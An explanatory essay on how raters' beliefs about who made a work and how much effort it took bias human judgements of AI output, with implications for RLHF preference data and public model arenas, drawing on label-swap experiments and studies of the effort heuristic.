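# How beliefs about effort and authorship bias human ratings of AI output

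## What human feedback is and what raters know about its source

When people rate a text, a picture or a chatbot's answer, they respond both to the work and to their beliefs about who or what made it and how much effort it took. This matters because developers train artificial intelligence (AI) systems partly on people's ratings, and researchers rely on ratings to evaluate them.

In *Exercises in Style* (1947), the French writer Raymond Queneau tells the same story about a quarrel on a bus in ninety-nine styles. For *The human-authorship halo*, Haverals and Martin (2025) had OpenAI's language model GPT-4 retell the story in thirty of those styles. They showed readers Queneau's version, in English translation, beside GPT-4's and asked which better captured the style. One style, "The rainbow", uses the colours of the rainbow in reverse order. Of the readers who saw GPT-4's "rainbow" passage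 under GPT-4's name, 35.5% chose it, compared with 66.7% of those who saw the same passage under Queneau's name.

That example overstates the effect. Each figure comes from a different group of about thirty readers, and the false labels also attributed Queneau's text to GPT-4. "The rainbow" also shows one of the three largest shifts among the thirty styles, and in five styles the shift ran the other way. Across all thirty styles, 556 readers made 2,780 choices, and GPT-4 went from narrowly losing with 47.8% under true labels to clearly winning with 61.5% under false ones. That gap of 13.7 percentage points is a better measure of the effect's size.

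### How people's choices train a model

Human feedback means the ratings, choices or comments people give on AI output, which developers or researchers use to train or evaluate AI systems. In training, it is usually a yes-or-no verdict on an answer, a ranking of several answers, or a comment in plain language (Lodoen and Orchard, 2025, *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

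The training method in their title, RLHF for short, has shaped chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude since 2022. In outline it works like this. A language model writes two or more answers to the same prompt, and a person picks the better one. Many such picks make up the preference data. Developers then fit a reward model, a separate model that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, its prediction of how much people would like that answer. In the standard form, which Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, set out, the difference between two scores gives the probability of a pick:

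P(a person prefers answer A to answer B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two answers have equal scores, each has an even predicted chance of being picked. An answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance, and one that leads by two points has about an 88% chance. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores to make the picks people actually made as probable as possible. Finally, they train the language model to produce answers with high predicted reward, with a penalty for moving far from its starting behavior, because the reward model's predictions are most reliable for answers like those it learned from. Some methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the picks.

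Developers use a reward model because human ratings are slow and expensive to collect. Even so, Meta's researchers collected over a million two-way comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023). As Hahm and colleagues stress, each comparison records which answer the rater chose but not why, so choices based on accuracy look the same in the data as choices based on a belief about the source.

### What the people who train models know

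Developers decide what their raters know. For InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, OpenAI's researchers screened applicants, wrote detailed instructions for each task and answered questions in a shared chat room, as they report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) classes this as an "extension" arrangement, in which raters stand in for the designers' own judgement, and notes that agreeing with the researchers less than 75% of the time counted against an applicant. The raters OpenAI selected still agreed with one another on only 72.6% of comparisons, which leaves a good deal of room for their tastes and anything else they bring to the task.

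Researchers who have published their task instructions tell raters plainly that the responses come from AI. Raters for *AlpacaFarm* (2023) read that they would "rate an AI model's responses to instructions". The guidelines in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describe "two responses from different AI models". The instructions in *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025), which paid online workers one cent per comparison, refer to "two AI-generated answers". A rater who believes such instructions has no reason to favour either answer as the human one.

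Beliefs about machines can still affect ratings. The *AlpacaFarm* instructions also warn that AI responses "are often repetitive" and often contain invented information, so the researchers gave raters a low opinion of the AI before the first comparison. An opinion that affects both answers equally should cancel out when a rater chooses between them, but it may not when a rater scores each answer alone. Raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference* did both, giving each response marks from 1 to 5 on five scales before ranking the pair. The opinion also won't cancel out if one answer reads as more machine-like than the other.

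### Arenas, evaluation studies and everyday use

An arena is a public website where visitors compare two anonymous AI answers and their votes rank the models. The best-known one began as Chatbot Arena and has since been called LMArena and Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) describes the procedure. A visitor types a prompt and gets answers from two models that the site has drawn and labeled "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for A, for B, for a tie, or to reject both answers as bad. A vote for A or B is called a decisive vote. The visitor learns the models' names only after voting.

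Arena votes serve both evaluation and training. Arena says on its *How It Works* page that it shares some of visitors' feedback with model developers, and LMArena told its users that their preferences "have already changed how models are trained". LMArena has an interest in claiming this influence, but developers do have reason to care about a ranking that the public watches.

Anonymity on an arena hides which AI wrote an answer, but voters still know that an AI wrote it, and they keep their general expectations of AI. Those expectations can change. Chen and colleagues found that between May 2023 and August 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes on the same pairs of unchanged models rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, even though voters could not see the models' names. In 2024, when most of the votes were cast, the stronger model's share of decisive votes stayed flat. This is evidence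 about rising standards much more than about dislike of machines, but it supports the point about cancelling, that a belief that applies equally to both answers can change absolute verdicts without changing the choice between them.

Evaluation studies are more varied. People rate AI output, often against human work, to measure how good it is, and the researchers may give true authorship labels, false ones or none. An authorship label is any statement to the rater that a human, an AI or both made the work. One item in a pair can be human-made and the other not, so a rater's beliefs about machines can affect which one they prefer. A study that uses labels can therefore report that people prefer human writing when its raters were responding to the label "human" rather than the writing.

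Ordinary users also judge AI output when they ask a chatbot about a rash or a tax form and decide whether to act on the answer. They know which product they are using and have probably heard what others think of it. They also see how long the answer takes and sometimes the model's reasoning. Most of these judgements are not recorded, but some become training data. Lodoen and Orchard reproduce a ChatGPT screen on which a user can choose between two responses, and they presume the choice will be used to train a future reward model.

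### What a label does to a judgement

Attribution bias is a change in how people judge a work that is caused only by changing its authorship label. Measuring it requires keeping the work the same while changing the label, which Haverals and Martin did with three randomly assigned groups of readers.

Readers in the blind condition saw the passages labeled "A" and "B", and the task never mentioned AI. Those in the true-label condition saw each passage under its real author's name, Queneau or GPT-4, and those in the swapped-label condition saw the names reversed. Blind readers chose GPT-4's version 55.3% of the time, slightly more often than chance. True labels lowered that share by 7.5 points, and swapped labels raised it by 6.2. The 13.7-point difference between the two labeled conditions is the simplest estimate of attribution bias.

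If the researchers had run only the true-label condition, a preference for the passages under Queneau's name might have meant that Queneau wrote better. The blind condition provides evidence against that explanation. But blind readers differ from the others in more than one way, since nothing has made them think about AI, and some may guess the author anyway. Comparing true with swapped labels avoids this problem because both groups see labels and know that one text comes from an AI, and they differ only in which text they think that is.

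Because both labels change together, the 13.7 points cannot be separated into a penalty for the supposed machine and a bonus for the supposed human. Some of the shift among human readers may also reflect respect for a named writer, since the supposed human was a celebrated author. Over two thirds of the readers had no prior familiarity with the book, but a name and a translator's credit still look more distinguished than "AI-generated". Haverals and Martin repeated the test with the neutral labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", but only on AI models, not on people.

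### Who made it, and how hard it was to make

None of those labels mentioned effort. A reader who marks down an "AI-generated" passage might object to a machine having written it, or might assume that it took a few seconds and so deserves little credit. Beliefs about authorship and effort usually occur together, which makes them easy to confuse.

Beliefs about effort and authorship can pull a rater's judgement in different directions. Suppose an illustrator draws a poster in ten minutes, while a designer spends a week making another with an image generator, going through four hundred drafts and discarding nearly all of them. A rater who dislikes machine work will lean towards the illustrator's poster, while one who rewards effort will lean towards the designer's if told that it took a week.

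Effort can also vary when the author stays the same. The same chatbot model may give one answer at once and another after half a minute and a page of visible reasoning. The wait and the visible reasoning are effort cues, meaning anything that suggests work was done, and length may be one too. This makes beliefs about effort harder to deal with in training and in arenas than beliefs about authorship. Raters who are told that both answers come from an AI have no human author to favour, but one answer can still look like harder work than the other.

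### Four views of the tendency

Some think raters mark a work down simply because a machine made it, regardless of its quality or the labour that went into it. Others think an AI label lowers a work's ratings mainly because it suggests that nobody worked hard. A third view is that the label has only a modest, superficial effect, which appears in some tasks and fades when raters attend closely to the work. A fourth is that raters are not making a mistake, because who made a work and how much effort it took are part of what people value in it.

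The first two of these explanations make different predictions about a machine-made work that took a lot of labour. Telling raters about the labour should improve their ratings a lot if they value effort, but only a little if they object to machine authorship. The explanations also differ over the votes used to rank and train models, where every answer comes from an AI. A penalty for machine authorship would have little effect on those votes, whereas a reward for apparent effort could affect every comparison.

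If the bias comes from what raters believe about the author, hiding the author removes the bias as long as raters can't guess who it was. Hiding the author is a partial fix at best if the text itself still contains cues about effort, and it is hardly necessary if the effect is superficial. Replacing human raters with AI judges (language models that rate or compare outputs) would help only if those models had not learned the same biases from human writing and feedback. For users, the dispute is over whether a label or a delay changes how much they trust and rely on an answer when its quality is the same.

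Experiments can make progress on all of that, but they can do less to settle the claim that authorship and effort are part of a work's value. Swapping labels can show that a reader's verdict changed with the author's name, but whether it should have changed depends on what the reader was supposed to judge. The readers of "The rainbow" were asked only which passage better fitted a style, and the author's name is hard to defend as a reason for that choice.

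## The view that raters mark work down because a machine made it

If machine authorship lowers ratings by itself, people should rate the same poem lower when it is credited to ChatGPT than to a person, whatever the poem is about and however researchers introduce it. *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest set of tests of this kind, with sixteen experiments and 27,491 participants. The researchers preregistered each experiment, recording their plan before collecting the data.

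In a typical experiment, American adults on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, each read one short poem or story by ChatGPT. The researchers told some readers, chosen at random, that an AI had written it and told the others that "a participant in a prior study" had. Readers then rated the piece for quality, creativity and enjoyment, or in later experiments for its general appeal. The supposed human author was unnamed, so fame can't explain a preference for the human label, as it might if the piece were credited to a famous writer such as Raymond Queneau.

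Readers gave stories lower ratings when they were labeled as AI-written. *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross, puts the average drop at 6.2%, which would take a story from 5 out of 7 to about 4.7. Researchers call this the AI disclosure penalty. *The authenticity penalty*, a summary for publishers, reports that it was statistically significant in fourteen of the sixteen experiments and gives its size as d = 0.24, or about a quarter of the usual spread among readers' ratings. At that size, a random reader who saw the human label would give a higher rating than a random reader who saw the AI label about 57% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. An effect this small on each reader is still easy to detect in a large group.

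### Attempts to remove the penalty

How hard the penalty was to change is more striking than its size. Raj told Dolan (2026), for *People consistently devalue creative writing generated by artificial intelligence*, that the team had tried to "break" the effect. The paper's *Online Appendix* describes every attempt.

The researchers began by comparing first-person with third-person narration, poetry with prose, and sad pieces with happy or neutral ones. They expected a larger penalty where the writing seemed more human, but found no consistent pattern. In one experiment with 2,739 readers, the penalty on creativity and enjoyment was smaller for stories about aliens than for stories about people. When the team repeated the test with 3,510 readers, that difference did not reappear, and the penalty was larger for stories about animals on two of the three measures.

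The researchers then asked some of 3,590 readers to rate a piece for its artistry and the rest to rate it for its objective quality and coherence. The penalty was about the same in both groups. This is some evidence against the view that raters will ignore the author once they have a clear, practical standard, though the pieces were still fiction and "coherence" leaves a lot of room for taste.

The researchers next tried to change beliefs about AI by having some readers first read an article about its impressive emotional or intellectual abilities. The article raised their opinion of those abilities but did not reduce the penalty. The researchers also gave the AI a name, a gender and a picture, which made the penalty worse in the first full test but made no clear difference in two further tests.

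The experiments ran from March 2023 to June 2024, and the penalty showed no sign of shrinking during that time. Models have improved enormously since then, so we can't tell from these results whether readers now penalize AI work less.

The experiments leave two other gaps. None included a group without a label, so they can't separate a penalty for the machine from a bonus for the person. They also provide little evidence about behavior. In the only experiment that put money at stake, readers could give up a ten-cent bonus to read another piece by the same kind of author, and the label had no detectable effect on how many did. That experiment had only 864 readers and found no clear penalty in the ratings either, unless the AI had been given human traits, so it is weak evidence that the penalty affects ratings but not behavior.

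### What perceived authenticity explains

Raj and colleagues think the label lowers ratings because it makes a work seem less authentic. Their evidence is a mediation analysis, a statistical method that splits the effect of a label into a part that runs through some other judgement and a part that does not:

total effect = direct effect + (effect of label on authenticity × effect of authenticity on rating)

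*The authenticity penalty* reports that the AI label lowered ratings by 0.327 points in the eight experiments that measured perceived authenticity. Readers who saw the label found the work less authentic, and that difference can account for 0.292 points, or about nine-tenths of the drop. The remaining 0.034 was too small to distinguish from zero.

This does not show that lost authenticity caused the lower ratings, because the researchers randomly assigned the label but could not assign how authentic a story seemed. A reader who disliked a story because of its label might then call it inauthentic, and the calculation would give the same result. The *Online Appendix* lists emotional response, meaningfulness and perceived effort among the other measures that could account for the penalty in at least one experiment. It settles on authenticity because that measure worked most consistently and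 the researchers found it the most elegant explanation. Those are reasonable grounds for choosing authenticity as a hypothesis, but they do not test whether it caused the penalty.

Readers may use "authentic" partly to mean "made by a person who had something to express". If so, calling a machine's story inauthentic comes close to repeating the label that says a machine wrote it. This reading fits the view that raters object to machine authorship itself, but it also means that the authenticity result adds less support for that view than the sixteen label experiments do.

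### Choosing between two labeled texts

Raj's readers each rated one piece. In other experiments, such as the one with Queneau's bus story, raters chose between a human text and an AI text. To make the AI versions of that story, Haverals and Martin gave GPT-4 the plainest of Queneau's retellings and a one-line instruction such as "Rewrite the story as a science fiction version". They used whatever it returned, removing only phrases like "Here is the rewritten version". Each reader judged five of the thirty pairs.

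Readers who saw labels took about 90 seconds to decide, compared with 116 for those who saw none. This fits the idea that readers use a label as a shortcut, though the times alone can't show what they were doing with it.

Readers could check the lipogram, a passage written without the letter "e", against its rule. Barbara Wright's English translation of Queneau keeps to the rule, while GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. Under true labels, 12 of 31 readers chose GPT-4's passage, compared with 6 of 33 under swapped labels, when they believed a human had written it. So the human label did not help the rule-breaking text with these readers, whereas AI models doing the same task judged it more leniently under that label.

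The lipogram result is what one would expect if people rely on labels only when the text leaves them unsure. But the numbers are too small to show that a checkable rule protects people from attribution bias, and a difference of this size could easily be chance. In the science fiction pair, where no rule settles the choice, readers also chose GPT-4's version slightly more often under its own name (19 of 31) than under Queneau's (18 of 33), the opposite of what a bias against machines would produce. The lipogram test needs repeating with many rules and many more readers.

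*Human Bias in the Face of AI* (Zhu, Weissburg and colleagues, 2025) used the same three conditions on more ordinary writing. In the first task, raters chose whether the opening of a Wikipedia article or an AI rephrasing of it was more readable. In the second, they compared a human summary of a news article with an AI summary. In the third, they compared two persuasive texts on a topic such as banning sales of petrol cars. The AI texts came from GPT-4o, Claude 2 and a small Llama model. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, made 16,200 judgements.

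The table gives the share of choices that went to the AI text in both studies. The last column is the attribution bias, the difference in that share between swapped and true labels.

| Task | No labels | True labels | Swapped labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Literary style (Haverals and Martin) | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| Rephrasing (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.2% | 35.2% | 68.4% | 33.2 points |
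| News summaries (Zhu and colleagues) | 55.0% | 39.2% | 76.5% | 37.3 points |
| Persuasion (Zhu and colleagues) | 51.1% | 36.3% | 68.4% | 32.1 points |

Zhu and colleagues describe their result as a preference of "over 30%" for text labeled human, and that figure is easy to misread. Three workers judged each pair, and a text earned one point for each worker who chose it. Averaged over 600 pairs, a score of 1.5 out of 3 means an even split. In the rephrasing task, the human text scored 1.463 without labels and about 1.944 with true ones. The second score is 32.9% higher than the first, and this is where "over 30%" comes from. In terms of people, the share choosing the human text rose from 48.8% to 64.8%, or 16 percentage points. (For persuasion, the paper's text gives a rise of 26.1%, but its own table implies about 30%.)

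Workers in the blind condition had to guess which text was which before choosing. They guessed wrong half the time for rephrasing and persuasion, which is no better than chance. For summaries they were wrong 43.1% of the time, which is better than chance over 1,800 judgements. Asking them to guess also made them think about AI before they chose, so they were not as blind as Haverals and Martin's readers. Neither problem affects the comparison between true and swapped labels, where the same AI text gained 32 to 37 points when it was labelled as human.

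That is more than twice the shift Haverals and Martin found, and the reason is not obvious. A Wikipedia paragraph and its rephrasing may be so alike that the label is the most noticeable difference between them, whereas Queneau's retellings and GPT-4's often look nothing like each other. Or workers earning around fifty cents a task may have relied on the label because it was the quickest way to answer. Either explanation would mean that the label matters most when raters have little else to judge by, or little reason to look for anything else.

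### When a person did part of the work

A lot of writing now combines human and AI work. If raters object to machine authorship, it matters how much AI help triggers the objection.

In Raj and colleagues' experiments, readers rated writing lower even when they were told that AI had only helped with it. The clearest test used prize-winning short stories from a competition run by the magazine *Writer's Digest*. Some of the 1,572 readers were told that a participant had written the story, some that an AI model had, and some that a participant had written it using an AI model. The *Online Appendix* reports that the second group rated the story's appeal 0.393 points lower than the first group did, and the third group rated it 0.390 points lower. Because people had presumably written these stories without AI, the result also counters the suspicion that readers in the other experiments were reacting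 to flat AI prose. Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins also found a penalty for both AI-written and AI-assisted messages in a preregistered experiment with 547 people.

Raters look more forgiving in experiments that tell them what the AI did. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *How Does the Disclosure of AI Assistance Affect the Perceptions of Writing?*, had people write short essays and stories alone, with ChatGPT as an editor, or with ChatGPT producing the first draft. Another 786 people, about half of whom knew how each piece was written, then scored the 407 pieces. Knowing that ChatGPT had written the first draft lowered the scores of both essays and stories, but knowing that it had only edited the piece lowered the scores of stories alone.

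The penalty also varied with raters' confidence in their own writing. When they knew an essay was AI-drafted, confident writers took off about a third of a star out of five, and less confident writers took off about a quarter. Disclosure reduced the number of AI-drafted essays in the top-rated tenth. Li and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a much weaker model than today's, so their results reflect early attitudes to AI help.

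Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, found a sharper divide. They showed 505 people comments on news stories, half of them containing a logical fallacy such as a hasty generalization. Each person saw every comment under the same one of four labels, or under none, and rated how logical it was from 1 to 5. The average ratings of the flawed comments fell into two groups:

| Label on the flawed comments | Average rating |
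|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

People mostly took "human with AI assistance" to mean a person's ideas with some polish from AI, and "AI with human assistance" to mean the reverse. Ratings seem to have depended on where the ideas came from, and AI help with the wording did not lower them.

The wording in Raj's experiments, "a participant using an AI model", leaves unclear who did what, and a suspicious reader may assume that the participant typed a sentence and the AI did the rest. If so, the penalty for assistance is largely a penalty for suspected machine authorship, and a more exact description would shrink it. That would explain why disclosed editing did no harm to Li's essays, but not why it hurt the stories, where readers may regard the wording itself as the author's job. Pictures seem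 to fall between the two patterns. *Will AI art devalue human creativity?* reports that people on average valued joint work by an artist and an AI less than human work and more than AI work.

Some of the penalty also falls on the author rather than the text. McGuire, in *Creative Collaboration With Artificial Intelligence Negatively Impacts Creator Reputation*, compared work by a person and an AI with work by two people. Raters did not reliably mark the AI-assisted work down, but they thought worse of the person who had made it. Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship*, also found that disclosing AI help generally made writers seem less trustworthy, caring, competent and likable, especially in social writing. Perhaps the clearest example of writing where readers care about the author is a thank-you note. Raters may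 therefore give quite different answers about the same piece depending on whether they are asked about "the author" or "the text".

### Is the penalty only about creative writing?

Most of the evidence comes from stories, poems and pictures. Many people think of art as one person expressing something to another, so they may resent a machine's poem without caring who summarized a report. If so, the penalty is real but is weak evidence of how people rate most of what chatbots do. The evidence is mixed even for fiction. *Know Your Author* (2026) found no reliable penalty among 254 readers of very short stories, and *Art-ificial Intelligence* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2023), an earlier set of experiments, found none either.

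The best reply is that Zhu and colleagues found their largest shift in news summarization, the least artistic of their tasks. Few people read a three-sentence summary for insight into its author, yet raters chose the AI's summaries 39.2% of the time under their true label and 76.5% of the time under a false one.

Studies in education and translation offer weaker evidence for the same view. Laupichler, Eigster and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, gave 145 medical students a practice exam with twenty questions by a lecturer and twenty by ChatGPT, labeling half of each set as human and half as AI. Students rated the wording of questions labeled as AI lower, whoever had written them. In the statistical model, the AI label cut the odds of a higher rating by 43%, but the ratings differed little, with all averages for wording between 5.44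 and 5.82 out of 7. The questions labeled as human also came first, so tiredness or boredom may explain some of the difference.

Cao and Zhou (2026), in *Human or machine?*, asked sixty translation students to grade and correct two translations labelled as human or AI work, with the labels swapped for half the students. The students trusted a translation less, graded it more cautiously and corrected it more heavily when they thought it came from AI. As trainees, they had a professional standard to apply, but each group had only thirty students.

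The news comments in *Label Over Logic?* are the most interesting case because their reasoning was either sound or flawed, so ratings could be checked against a right answer. People rated sound comments about the same under every label. When the reasoning was flawed, they were more forgiving of comments labeled "human", while unlabeled comments did no better than those labeled AI. This experiment therefore found a bonus for human authorship and little or no penalty for AI. The human label also made people worse at the task. Those who believed a person had written the comments spent less time on them and missed more of the errors.

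That result counts against the simplest version of the view, in which people start from a neutral judgement and take marks off for AI. The results from Zhu and from Haverals and Martin can't show whether there is a machine penalty as well as a human bonus, because the two labels always changed together. The distinction may not matter much to someone comparing human with AI work, since a bonus and a penalty would both favour the human. It matters more to someone rating AI work alone, where a human bonus can't apply but a machine penalty still could.

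The penalty does not always appear outside the arts either. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy. Labeling the message as the work of an expert AI rather than a human policy expert made no significant difference to how much it changed their minds or how accurate they thought it was, although 92% of those who saw a label believed it. Those participants read a single message, whereas Zhu's workers had to choose between a "human" and an "AI" text shown side by side. The art experiments also found a weaker penalty when people did not have to compare the two directly. But Nahar's participants saw only one label each, and their ratings of bad arguments still moved by most of a point on a five-point scale, so side-by-side comparison can't be the whole explanation.

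## The view that raters are rewarding effort

When people read that an AI wrote a story, most conclude that it took almost no time to write. On the effort view, this conclusion lowers their ratings more than the absence of a human author does. Raters treat the work that seems to have gone into something as a guide to its quality, a habit that psychologists call the effort heuristic.

The label changes what people believe about effort. In *Know Your Author*, readers of a 200-word story estimated how long the author had spent writing and refining it. The typical estimate was 148 minutes when the byline named "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", 75 minutes when there was no byline, and 6 minutes when the byline named the AI model Claude. These are geometric means, which limit the influence of a few very large guesses. Claude had written both stories in the experiment, so the difference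 comes from the byline.

Changing the label therefore changes at least two beliefs at once. In the simplest case, their effects on a rating add up:

effect of the AI label = effect of machine authorship + effect of lower assumed effort

An experiment that changes only the label measures the total on the left. The penalty of about 6% that Raj and colleagues found could come from either term on the right or from both.

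### Ratings when only the stated hours change

In *The effort heuristic*, Kruger, Wirtz and colleagues (2004) varied how much effort raters were told a work had taken and kept the author the same. People had made all the works, so dislike of machines could not have affected the ratings.

In the first experiment, participants rated a poem for quality and for how much they liked it, and estimated what a poetry magazine would pay for it. Some read that the poet had spent 4 hours on it, and others read that it had taken 18. The 18-hour group rated the poem higher and estimated a higher payment.

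The second experiment used two paintings by Deborah Kleven, *12 Lines* and *Big Abstract*. Half the participants read that *12 Lines* had taken 4 hours and *Big Abstract* 26, and the other half read the reverse. Swapping the hours, like swapping authorship labels, keeps any real difference in quality between the paintings the same for both groups. Participants preferred *12 Lines* when they thought it had taken longer, and tended to prefer *Big Abstract* when they thought it had taken longer. Self-described art experts relied on the stated hours about as much as novices did.

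In the third experiment, participants rated a piece of medieval armour after reading that the blacksmith had worked on it for either 15 or 110 hours. Half saw a sharp photograph and half saw a low-resolution one. The longer time raised ratings, especially when the photograph was low-resolution. Effort is often a fair guide to quality, and people seem to rely on it more when they can't easily judge quality for themselves.

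If the armour result carries over to AI output, beliefs about effort should matter most for answers that raters can't easily check, such as a long explanation of a tax rule, and least for answers they can check by running code or looking up a fact. That pattern might also help explain why Zhu and colleagues found large label effects for pairs of paragraphs that hardly differed.

### A partly successful replication

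Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated the first two experiments. Their first attempt, with Mechanical Turk workers, supported the painting result but not the poem result. They then revised the poem experiment and ran it again on Prolific, with mixed results. They did not repeat the armour experiment, so the claim that effort matters more when quality is hard to judge has less support than the painting result.

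The effort cue may have worked better with the paintings because participants saw two durations. They could see that 26 hours is more than 4, but a reader who sees only "18 hours" has to decide whether that is a long time to spend on a poem. If this is right, effort cues should influence people who compare two answers, as raters do when they produce preference data, more than people who score one answer alone.

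Another explanation is that the painting experiment makes its purpose obvious. Participants who read two very different durations can guess that the researchers are interested in time, and some may give the answer they think the researchers want. We can't tell from the mixed record which explanation is right. The difference matters for AI ratings because raters choosing between two chatbot answers usually see no stated hours and have no hypothesis to guess.

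### When more work makes a thing look worse

Effort can also count against a work. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, argue that people can draw on at least two rules of thumb, "good art takes effort" and "good art takes talent." In one experiment, they explicitly presented participants with one of these ideas. In another, they only changed whether participants first judged the quality of the work or the talent of the artist. In both, participants inferred high quality from high effort when they had the effort idea in mind, but not when they had the talent idea in mind.

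Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The effort heuristic in little-c evaluations*, found a reversal. Students rated the creativity of twenty drawings from an earlier creativity test and were told whether the person who drew them had put in a lot of effort or a little. Across three experiments, ratings were lower when students were told the effort was high. The drawings were examples of everyday creativity ("little-c"), not professional work, and raters may well take high effort on a modest sketch as a sign that the person can't draw.

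Nobody knows in advance which of these rules people will apply to a machine. A chatbot that spends two minutes on a simple sum might look thorough, or it might look weak. This makes the effort view hard to use and hard to test. If higher ratings after more work confirm the view, and lower ratings only show that raters were thinking about talent, no result could count against it. The view can be tested only if its proponents specify when effort should raise ratings.

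### Watching work and doing it

The best-known evidence that people reward visible work by machines comes from research on services. In 2011, Ryan Buell and Michael Norton described a "labour illusion", in which people valued a service more when they could see work being done for them, regardless of how much was actually done. People sometimes even preferred a website that showed its work and made them wait longer to one that gave identical results instantly.

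Companies already design products to make effort visible. *Effort Heuristic*, a blog post by the agency Cocomore, describes comparison sites that show a loading bar alongside the names of the airlines they are checking, and a DHL parcel tracker that displays each stage of the route.

The labour illusion extends the effort view to work that nobody thinks a person did. Kruger's participants were crediting a poet, a painter or a blacksmith, whereas someone watching a travel site check one airline after another knows that a computer is searching. If people reward the computer's visible work, they might also reward a chatbot's visible reasoning, or text that appears gradually on screen before an arena vote. But customers may value a service more because the display reassures them, without thinking that the flights it found are any better. The labour illusion is therefore stronger evidence about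 satisfaction with a service than about ratings of its output.

People also seem to apply the heuristic to their own work. Jiga-Boy, Toma and Corneille (2014), in *Work More, Then Feel More*, asked 35 students to write an advertising slogan for an energy drink. They told one group to take their time, come up with as many slogans as possible and then pick one, and told the other to use the first slogan that came to mind. Students in the first group thought more highly of their slogans, but independent judges found no difference in quality. With so few students, the judges could easily have missed a real difference.

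Even so, the result suggests a source of bias that no label would remove. Someone who has rewritten a prompt ten times may overrate the final picture because of the effort it took. This should matter less in an arena, where the visitor's effort is the same for both answers.

### Perceived effort in judgements of AI art

Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues (2023), in *Humans versus AI*, included effort in an experiment on authorship labels. They took thirty paintings from ArtBreeder, a website that generates images by machine learning, and labelled each one "human-created" or "AI-created" at random for each participant. The 149 participants in the first study rated each painting from 1 to 5 on how much they liked it and on its beauty, profundity and monetary value. The human label raised all four ratings.

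A second study, with about 150 more people, found the same thing. Participants also rated how much effort and time they thought had gone into each painting, and how strongly it suggested a story to them. The size of the label's effect on liking and beauty varied with perceived effort and story, while its effect on profundity and worth varied instead with how favourably participants felt about AI.

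This gives the effort view only limited support. Perceived effort did not alter the label's effect on how much Bellaiche's participants thought a painting was worth. Yet monetary value is the judgment one would most expect effort to affect, because Kruger's participants put higher prices on the poem and the paintings when they thought these had taken longer to make.

The finding also differs from the effort view's claim that the label lowers perceived effort, which in turn lowers the rating. Bellaiche and colleagues found moderation, meaning that the label mattered more at some levels of perceived effort than at others. Moderation can occur whether or not the effort view's claim is true, and the claim can be true without moderation.

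An older experiment comes closer to changing effort directly. According to Bellaiche and colleagues, Chamberlain and colleagues found in 2018 that people were less biased against computer-made art when they saw videos of robots making it. The videos may have reduced the bias by showing labour. But a robot at work also looks more like a human artist than software does, so the videos changed beliefs about the maker as well as about effort.

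### Effort or love?

People who complain that no effort went into an AI picture may mean that nobody put any love into it, rather than that it took too little time. A lack of love or a lack of effort could explain why consumers react negatively to AI-made digital products. Rix, Berger and colleagues (2025) describe the reason as unclear in *The Algorithm Discount*, and they investigated it for digital news, partly through 41 interviews.

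The two explanations predict different ratings when a computer does the work. If raters reward effort as such, telling them that a computer spent a week on a picture should raise their ratings. If they reward love, that information should have very little effect, though learning that someone spent a week patiently refining the prompts might raise their ratings a lot.

In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) compared love and effort, but they asked people about their own creative work. Across three experiments with 651 people in the US and UK, work made with AI felt less authentic to its makers than work made without it. The makers' sense that it contained less of their love accounted for part of that gap, even after controlling for differences in effort, uniqueness, quality and expense. Someone judging a stranger's picture has much less information, and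 I'm guessing that they may use effort as a sign of love because effort is easier to see.

Surveys of attitudes add little evidence on whether raters reward effort. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), people who regularly look at digital creative work chose between human works with visible effort and AI works "without process". The options differed in both author and effort, so a preference for the human works could reflect either. Respondents also rated their agreement with statements such as "AI makes it harder to value originality". All the statements were critical of AI, so some of the agreement may reflect a tendency to agree with any statement. Respondents also said whether they would pay more for human-made work, but they did not have to pay anything.

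### Why a guess about effort can't show the cause

Several of these findings link ratings to participants' own estimates of effort. *Know Your Author* shows most clearly how misleading that link can be.

The experiment appears to support the effort view. Among readers who believed an AI had written the story, those who guessed that it took longer to write also tended to enjoy it more. The correlation was 0.37, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. It was 0.33 both among readers who saw a human byline and among those who saw no byline.

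However, the average ratings did not follow the estimated times. Readers thought the stories without a byline had taken about twelve times as long to write as the AI-labeled ones, yet rated them slightly lower overall, at 4.37 out of 7 versus 4.52. Stories with a human byline averaged 4.72. All these differences in ratings were small enough to be due to chance.

The researchers also ran an exploratory mediation analysis, as Raj and colleagues did for authenticity, with estimated time as the link between the label and enjoyment. These are the estimates for enjoyment of each story, in points on the seven-point scale, when the AI byline replaced the human one:

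| Story | Through estimated time | By any other route | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The Endless Summer" | −0.99 | +1.11 | +0.11 |
| "Firefly Summer" | −0.61 | +0.05 | −0.56 |

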